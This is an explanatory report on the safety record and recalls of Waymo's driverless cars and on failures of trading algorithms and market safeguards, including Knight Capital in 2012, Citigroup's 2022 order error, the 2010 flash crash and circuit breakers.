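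Insurance claims provide a separate check, because the people who file them have no reason to protect Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent models with modern safety equipment, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The comparison still includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

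Another objection is that Waymo drives mostly on mapped city streets. The benchmark uses the same kinds of street, so the comparison is fair for those streets but does not cover other roads. The figures exclude freeways, from which California banned Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate, there would be only about three deaths in 271 million miles of human driving. For crashes involving death or serious injury, Waymo's percentages imply a total of about three, against about 58 for human drivers. Even with such a small count, the reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent. The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. In June, Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it expected 1.2 for human drivers, but there is about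 a 30 per cent chance that average drivers would also have had none.

Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many deaths, but simulating past human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

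Some Waymo cars travel empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless cars in reported crashes were empty. In one comparison, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of driverless-car crashes, but in 44 per cent of those where the car had passengers. If every Waymo car had carried passengers and injuries had risen in the same proportion, its injury-crash rate would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 per cent below the benchmark. Waymo also notes that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82 per cent.

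The totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown quickly. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. That would be enough to notice if injuries doubled, but too few to compare deaths, because average human drivers would cause only about 0.2 deaths over the same distance. Waymo therefore relies on tests and a safety case to approve each new version, and on crash data to check later whether that process works.

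### Recalls and federal investigations

Federal investigators have mostly looked at specific mistakes by Waymo's cars. The longest-running case concerns school buses. Drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened the case in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

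In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that its cars would stop or begin to stop for a school bus, then drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

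More incidents followed in Austin in January 2026, and the NTSB is investigating them. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that in one of them, the car stopped behind a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it could proceed, and the assistant wrongly said yes. If so, the human check failed as well as the software.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished updating its cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but not conclusive, because those months include the summer holidays and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and reports it.

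NHTSA is also investigating a crash in Santa Monica, California, where a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in January 2026. HeadTopics reports that the nine-year-old girl had climbed out of a car stopped in traffic and suffered minor injuries. The Waymo car had been travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and NHTSA is examining whether the car should have driven more cautiously while parents were dropping off their children.

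Waymo's cars have also had trouble with temporary changes to the road. After the recall over freeway construction zones, the company filed two more in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo did not yet have a fix for this problem. The other came after a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's signals, but then something blocked its view of the officer.

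### Is a better average enough?

Koopman and Widen argue that a self-driving car can have a better average safety record than human drivers and still be unacceptably dangerous. In one of their examples, self-driving cars halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. If 100 people used to die each year, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would now die, 40 of them pedestrians. This would shift risk from people in cars to people on foot. Waymo's figures instead show 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, but one can only know this by counting those crashes separately.

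A car can also create danger without crashing. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which driverless taxis interfered with its work, for example by stopping in the way of emergency vehicles. Crash statistics don't count a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. Koopman and Widen also asked in 2024 what would happen if a disaster cut the power to traffic lights. HeadTopics reported that during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and the company had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. An average over millions of ordinary miles gives little warning of a failure that affects a whole fleet at once.

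Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. One could require cars to pose less overall risk than human drivers. Others could require them to obey traffic laws, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, and respond safely to conditions outside those they were designed for. A car that rolled through stop signs would fail even if a study showed that doing so prevented rear-end collisions.

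One objection to strict constraints is that they could delay cars that save lives. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares Waymo's results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. He also quotes a co-author of a book on autonomous driving, who argues that regulators would halt a drug trial that had caused as many deaths as self-driving cars have. The second comparison is weak because patients die in many drug trials, and what matters is whether more of them die with the drug than without it. The first comparison also has limits, because a drug usually stays the same after its trial, while Waymo keeps changing its software and moving into new cities.

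The definition also leaves open who should choose the constraints and how to resolve conflicts between them. A rule that makes cars pull over whenever they are unsure might protect their passengers but block a fire engine. Still, the definition describes the school-bus problem better than an average does. Waymo's cars could have an excellent injury record and still pass stopped buses, because most violations happen when no child is in the way. NHTSA's recall powers already follow this principle, since the agency can act on a specific defect without first showing that a car is more dangerous than the average driver.

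## How could one firm's trading software lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept trading on 212 customer orders after filling them, and no automatic check blocked the extra trades. A federal rule already required brokers to have such checks. Europe later adopted more detailed rules, but in May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London clicked past hundreds of warnings and sent $189 billion of mistaken orders to a trading algorithm.

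### What trading algorithms did

Some trading algorithms decide what to buy or sell, and others only carry out the decision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which regulators usually call RTS 6, makes this distinction in its rules for firms that use trading algorithms under MiFID II, the EU's law on financial markets.

Execution algorithms split a large "parent" order into small "child" orders, because buyers would lower their bids if they saw a million shares for sale at once. One common type aims to match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which counts each trade in proportion to its size. If 1,000 shares trade at $10 and 3,000 at $10.20, the VWAP is $10.15. To stay close to the VWAP, the algorithm trades more when the market is busy. If a tenth of the day's trading usually happens in the first half-hour, it sells about 100,000 of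 the million shares in that half-hour.

A market-making algorithm might offer to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.02, earning two cents each time it does both. It has to update these prices as soon as the market moves, or faster traders will buy from it at the old price. Arbitrage algorithms look for price differences. If a share costs $10.00 on one exchange and a buyer on another is bidding $10.01, the algorithm buys on the first and sells on the second. The first program to do this closes the gap, so a program that is a fraction of a second slower can miss the profit.

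The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, describes such firms as a major source of liquidity, which is the ability to trade without moving the price much. But a business that earns a cent or two per trade has to make far too many trades for anyone to approve one by one.

### An old function on the eighth server

Knight handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router, split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains what went wrong with the router. The SEC's order was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

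The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While it was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the function once the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program but didn't retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that the function would no longer stop when an order was complete.

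In July 2012, Knight prepared for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

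When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

Several mistakes over nine years combined to cause the failure. Knight could probably have prevented it by deleting the old function, choosing a new flag, retesting the counter or updating the last server.

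### How the loss grew

The averages below come from dividing the SEC's totals by 45 minutes or by the number of orders or trades.

| | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | About 19,000 per customer order, or 1,500 a second |
| Shares traded | 397 million | About 100 per trade |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | About $148 million a minute |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | About $10 million a minute |

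Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own, in 74 others. Its own trading moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. To close these positions, Knight then had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold short. It lost about 7 per cent of the positions' value, and some of that loss may have come after the 45 minutes.

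Knight had received a warning before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 a.m., its software sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled". Different orders had triggered these messages, but the same missing code was the cause. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who read the first e-mail when it arrived would have had almost an hour and a half to investigate before trading began at 9:30.

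When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account where Knight held trades that its software could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. At the average pace, the positions passed the limit in less than a second, too fast for even an employee who knew the limit and was watching closely to react. The positions eventually grew to more than 3,300 times the limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

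The account also held positions from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Technicians looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Reverting to the previous version is a common response to a faulty update, but incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. If Knight spread orders evenly across the servers, the share of orders going to a faulty server rose from one eighth to 100%.

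### Four controls that could have stopped it

A reconciliation check compares the orders leaving a router with those that entered it. For each parent order, it applies the condition

F + O + N ≤ Q

where F is the number of shares already traded, O is the number in child orders still open, N is the size of the next child order and Q is the number the customer requested. If a customer wants 500 shares and Knight has traded 400 and has orders open for the other 100, the check blocks any further order.

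The check has to keep its own count, because Power Peg's counter had stopped working. It also has to come after the router. Knight's other systems checked orders before they reached the router, but there was nothing wrong with the 212 customer orders. The router had a price limit, but the limit did not apply to these orders because Knight had received them before the market opened.

A firm-wide capital limit blocks new orders once the firm has too much money at risk. It must count open orders as well as completed trades. If a firm with a $10 million limit holds $8 million of shares and has open orders to buy $5 million more, a check that counts only its holdings would allow another $2 million of orders, and the firm could end up with $15 million. Knight's position limits for some trading groups had this flaw. The limit must also add purchases and short sales together, because subtracting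 one from the other would have made Knight's $6.65 billion of positions look like $350 million. A properly counted limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds at its average pace.

A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders at once. It doesn't reverse completed trades, so the losses it prevents depend on how soon someone uses it. If Knight had cut off the router five minutes after the market opened, it would have lost about $50 million, assuming it lost money at the average rate. Staff must also stop the program that creates the orders, or it will send new ones.

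Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the router, which normally handled at least 1 per cent of US share trading, would also have stopped legitimate customer orders. An employee who is unsure of the cause may hesitate to do that, so a firm needs to decide in advance when staff should disconnect a system before investigating.

The simplest safeguard would have been to have a second person check the installation, which the SEC concluded could have revealed the missed server. A reviewer can make the same mistake as the technician, so an automatic comparison of the software on all eight servers would have been more dependable. OSHA suggests a similar comparison of checksums for robots' safety settings.

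### The rules in the United States and Europe

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and all of it applied from 30 November 2011, eight months before the failure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors or duplicates. With limited exceptions, these checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control" and can't be left to its customers, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Brokers must also review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

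RTS 6 is more specific, as the table shows.

| Control | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Reject orders that indicate duplicates | Compare the firm's records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time if they provide real-time data; disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
| Capital limit | Reject orders that would exceed it | Block orders that threaten the firm's own risk limits; count every order as soon as it goes to an exchange |
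| Kill switch | No explicit requirement | Be able to cancel any or all open orders immediately, and identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each one |
| Second reviewer | No explicit requirement | Have a designated person review every material change before it takes effect |

The SEC still held Knight responsible. The rule had no specific requirements for installing code or responding to failures, but the SEC held that its general demand for "reasonably designed" controls covered both. A general rule can cover problems it does not list, but a firm may learn what the rule requires only after an accident. Compliance with detailed rules is easier to check in advance.

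RTS 6 also requires firms to test algorithms away from live markets, set limits before using them, and check each year that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds. Knight's router made an average of about 7,400 trades every five seconds, so alerts can supplement automatic blocks but not replace them.

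Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule's requirements. The reviewers listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems mistakenly traded on test data. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

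Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. In the agency's announcement of the settlement, enforcement official Daniel Hawke said brokers must ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions" (SEC, 2013).

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

By 2022, large firms had many more automatic checks, and Citigroup's London subsidiary had most of the kinds Knight had lacked. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how an obvious mistake still got past them. On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one box for the value and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

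The trader checked a field that should have shown the order's value. But a data feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended amount. The software would have been safer if it had stopped when it had no price.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the trader overrode all at once without reading every one. One soft block concerned the order's total value, but because of the missing data it showed only that the software could not find the value. A final window showed the correct total for the remaining orders, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

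The table follows the order through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's figures.

| Stage | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader's mistaken order | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entering the algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to a VWAP algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
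| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

The automatic blocks removed most of the order. The algorithm also limited the damage because it was scheduled to spread the sales over the whole day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion. That was still about $100 million a minute. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

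The people supposed to monitor the trading did little to limit the loss. The team responsible was away on scheduled leave, and its replacements did not respond to 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While Citigroup's sales continued, the replacements called other trading desks and checked news services to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the first team at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

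The trader discovered the error at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing short position instead of the expected long one. Canceling the order took several attempts, the last of which succeeded at 9:10:30. At the average rate of sale, Citigroup sold more than $300 million of shares in that time.

### Why the warnings and limits were not enough

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. London did not add one until 11 days after the error. London already had a hard block for each stock, but its $2 billion limit was too high to catch most of the orders. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million.

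Another limit, which suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far after the order arrived, had become too loose. In March 2020, Citigroup raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and then did not review it until after the error. A tight limit blocks many legitimate orders in a volatile market, but the change should have had an end date. *Market Access*, by FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, also refers to returning temporary thresholds to their earlier values.

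The pop-up failed for a different reason. Traders who often see harmless warnings learn to dismiss them, much as drivers stop watching a car that rarely makes mistakes. The pop-up already listed 711 warnings, and adding another would have achieved nothing. RTS 6 addresses part of this problem by letting a firm override a block on an order only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. At Citigroup, the person who made the mistake could also dismiss the soft blocks.

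Hard blocks can cause losses as well. According to the PRA, in May 2018 Citigroup tried to transfer a client's holding by buying and selling the same 3.5 million shares at the same price. The two orders would have offset each other, but the exchange rejected both because they exceeded its size limit. Staff saw the alert for the purchase and resubmitted part of it, but did not see the alert for the sale until the auction had closed. Citigroup therefore bought two million shares without selling any, which pushed up the price, and lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

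The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order from the trader's screen to the exchange. An end-to-end test might have revealed that a missing price in one system could cause it to send a huge order to the next. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018.

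Pre-trade controls therefore work best when they act without waiting for a person, cover the whole order and are applied at the last point before orders reach the market. Citigroup lost about a tenth as much as Knight, although its mistaken order was far larger. This comparison is only suggestive, because Citigroup's order was also being traded by a slow algorithm. Pre-trade controls also stop only orders that break a limit. If many firms' algorithms sell at once, each within its own limits, stopping them requires market-wide measures such as circuit breakers.

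In 2025, the FCA reviewed ten trading firms and found that all of them had adequate pre-trade controls, though some had unclear procedures for testing and installing algorithms. Its reviewers examined the firms' self-assessments and other documents, requested data and held meetings. Knight's own reviewers had also been satisfied with its paperwork, so this kind of assessment may miss a faulty router. The EU's markets regulator has since introduced non-binding guidance because national authorities were still supervising pre-trade controls and testing differently (ESMA, 2026). Nobody publishes how many mistaken orders firms' controls block each year, so there is no way to calculate how often the controls fail.

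## How did many trading algorithms fail together, and what stops that now?

Trading algorithms can fail together because each one reacts to prices and volumes that the others help to set. On 6 May 2010, US stock index futures fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, although investigators found no faulty program like Knight's. US exchanges now pause the whole market if it falls by 7 per cent in a day, and they keep each share's price within a moving band. China tried a similar pause in January 2016, but it seems to have hastened selling, and regulators withdrew it after four trading days.

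### Portfolio insurance in 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6 per cent, which is still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares or futures as prices fell. One fund could usually find buyers, but many funds used similar models, so the same fall led all of them to sell, and their selling pushed prices down further.

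A simple calculation shows why the number of funds matters. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 4 per cent, and each fund reacts to every 1 per cent fall by selling enough to lower prices by another 0.05 per cent. That extra fall causes more selling, which causes another, smaller fall. With N funds, k = 0.05 × N, and the total fall in per cent is

4 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 4/(1 − k)

With one fund, the original 4 per cent fall grows to only 4.2 per cent, so the fund's owner would hardly notice the effect. With ten funds the total fall is 8 per cent, and with 18 it is 40 per cent. With 20 or more, the selling continues until something outside the loop changes, such as new buyers arriving. Each fund could sell in this way without breaking a pre-trade limit.

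The presidential task force that investigated the 1987 crash documented heavy selling by portfolio insurers. Their selling can't have been the only cause, because prices also fell steeply in countries where few funds used portfolio insurance.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US markets were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. The crash began in the E-Mini, an electronically traded futures contract based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

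At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by CFTC and SEC staff, explains that the company used an algorithm set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that also took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

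| Time in New York (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3 per cent; high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had recently bought |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell; the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
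| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices soon begin to recover |
| 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling while prices are rising |
| 3:08 | The E-Mini is nearly back to its level before the crash |

High-frequency traders probably bought the first contracts the algorithm sold, but they rarely hold many for long. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined trading records for more than 15,000 accounts and classified 16 as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, roughly a twentieth of what the algorithm had to sell. Once they neared that level, they started selling too.

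By the time of the pause, buy orders waiting to be filled had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. The algorithm accounted for only part of the selling. Between 2:32 and 2:45 it sold about 35,000 contracts, out of more than 80,000 sold by all investors who were reducing their holdings. Longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

### How rising volume sped up the selling

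Tying the pace of a sale to trading volume is normally a precaution, because a busy market can absorb more selling. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth without bringing in new buyers.

Suppose that, without the algorithm, other traders would exchange U contracts a minute. Each contract the algorithm sells leads to m trades in total, counting the original sale and every resale within that minute. If the algorithm sells s contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are

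s′ = 0.09 × (U + m × s)

If m is below about 11, sales settle at 0.09U/(1 − 0.09m). The table uses U = 20,000.

| Trades for each contract the algorithm sells | Where its sales settle, per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 2,000 |
| 5 | About 3,300 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | They keep growing until it has sold everything |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many of the resales on 6 May started with the algorithm. The algorithm did speed up, from an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute until 2:45 to roughly 7,000 a minute after the pause. But it sold faster while prices were rising, so the pace of the sale can't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

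### How the crash reached single shares

Arbitrage traders spread the fall from futures to the stock market by buying cheap E-Mini futures and selling shares, or funds that track the S&P 500. Many firms that normally traded shares all day had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to check whether the price data were wrong, how much money was at risk and whether exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

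Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many paused at once, the market lost the buyers it needed. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Others switched to manual trading but could trade only some of their usual stocks, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

For some shares, the only orders left were stub quotes, which offered to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000. Market makers used them to meet a duty to quote prices at all times, and never expected anyone to accept them. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) describes how shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Many of the sellers were ordinary investors with stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once it falls to a chosen price.

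Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. This returned shares to investors who had sold them for a cent each, but not to those who had sold at half the normal price.

Uncoordinated pauses in trading may have made the May 2010 crash worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that moved sharply, while other exchanges kept trading them at full speed. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), some people thought this had sent orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it had given buyers time to arrive.

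### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff blamed the combination of a nervous market and one large, fast sale. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

J. R. Varma, a finance professor in India, found this explanation weak. In *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, he pointed out that the trouble seemed to start when high-frequency traders had bought only about 3,300 contracts, worth $180 million, not an unusually large amount. He called the claim that rising volume had sped up the algorithm "pure speculation" and wanted the staff to demonstrate it with a simulation. He was right that they had not shown how much this feedback contributed, but the link itself is less speculative, because a seller that follows volume must sell more when volume rises.

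The market data company Nanex argued that the algorithm never sent orders that would trade immediately, and so did not push prices down the way the staff described. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had trading data from Waddell & Reed, found that about half of the algorithm's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

Many people suspected high-frequency traders of causing the crash. In a 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders contributed to it but did not cause it. When the traders detected that a price was about to fall, they sold to the last buyers at the old price before slower traders could. This has little effect on a calm day, but it speeds up a fall when buyers are scarce. The version published in 2017 is more cautious and reports that the traders' pattern of trading did not change during the crash. They could still have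 contributed, because an unchanged strategy can do more damage when there are few buyers.

The agreement between this study and the official report is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. The staff who wrote the report based part of their account on an early version of the study, and some of the study's authors had worked for the CFTC.

Aldrich and colleagues provide a more independent check, using every order in the E-Mini market within ten price steps of the best price. They also built the kind of simulation Varma had asked for and found that a large sale in a stressed market could produce a similar crash. The official explanation is therefore possible, though other explanations may also fit the data.

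Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers suggestive evidence that a breakdown in arbitrage between markets also contributed. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices for the same shares stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and the shares affected first were also the first to crash. A seller in one market could then reach only the buyers in that market. This explanation complements the official one by describing why the large sale met so few buyers.

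### The spoofing case

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, his program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as the price changed, so they almost never traded. Hedgeweek reports that he changed these orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts through them. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million, and made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell orders waiting in the E-Mini market.

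Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme between 2009 and 2014 (U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*). In a separate civil case, he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders on several days, including 6 May 2010, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million (CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016)). A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of prison because he had helped the government identify other cheats (Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)).

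Sarao admitted that he contributed to an imbalance, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that he did. They found that orders far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. They could not rule out that some algorithms reacted to such orders, because the firms that owned them have not published how they worked. Sarao is also less likely to have been the main cause because he cancelled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and had used the same tactic on many other days without causing a crash.

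Large sales and nervous markets had occurred before without causing a crash like this one. The most plausible explanation is that several conditions combined on 6 May, and that removing one of them might have prevented the crash or made it much smaller.

Testing one program at a time can easily miss this kind of failure. The algorithm sold at the rate its user had chosen, and the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, as they did every day. Finding the problem in advance would have required running these programs together in a market with few buyers, but no firm had access to its competitors' programs.

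### Did the five-second pause stop it?

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, had a safeguard called Stop Logic. It paused trading when the next stop-loss orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6 per cent. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, which matched the waiting orders at a single price.

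Prices began to recover almost immediately afterwards. The five-second pause was too short for most people to reassess the market, so it probably helped by letting buy orders build up while no one could sell. It also broke the cycle of fast traders passing contracts to one another.

Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for the recovery. Reports of some trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been reaching the market later and later, so traders may have been looking at old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data system began labelling these reports as late, and the recovery started soon after. The researchers call this finding preliminary, and the pause may also have helped the data system catch up. The pause is still the simpler explanation, but we can't be sure from a single crash.

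### Circuit breakers and price bands

US exchanges had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but in 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow. The index fell by about 9 per cent at most, so the breakers did not trigger. The current thresholds, in force since 2013, are based on the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
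|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | All US stock trading pauses for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13 per cent | Trading pauses for another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20 per cent | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The 7 per cent threshold would have paused the market during the flash crash. A pause now covers every US stock exchange, so orders can't move to one that is still open.

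A second rule, called "limit up-limit down", covers individual shares. It bans trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most shares in large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, with wider bands for smaller companies and very cheap shares. If a share's average price is $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on all exchanges.

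This rule would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades. It would probably not have stopped the broader fall, because the band moves down with the price. A price that falls steadily by 1 per cent a minute is only about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, so it never reaches the edge of a 5 per cent band. It would have to fall by about 2 per cent a minute to do so, and the E-Mini fell by a little over 1 per cent a minute during the worst of the flash crash. The market-wide breaker is needed for falls like this one.

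US regulators also banned stub quotes in late 2010. Market makers now have to keep their quotes within a set distance of the current price.

### How the safeguards have performed

The price bands had a difficult test on 24 August 2015, when the S&P 500 fell by about 5 per cent at the opening after losses in China. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide breaker, but the bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single share. When many of the shares in a basket had not opened or were paused, traders could not tell what the fund was worth. They offered very low prices or stopped trading it, which triggered more pauses.

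Some funds resumed trading and were immediately paused again. The bands limited how far prices could move at one time but did not bring buyers back. Exchanges later changed the procedure so that trading in a paused share restarts through an auction on its main exchange, and other exchanges have to wait for that auction.

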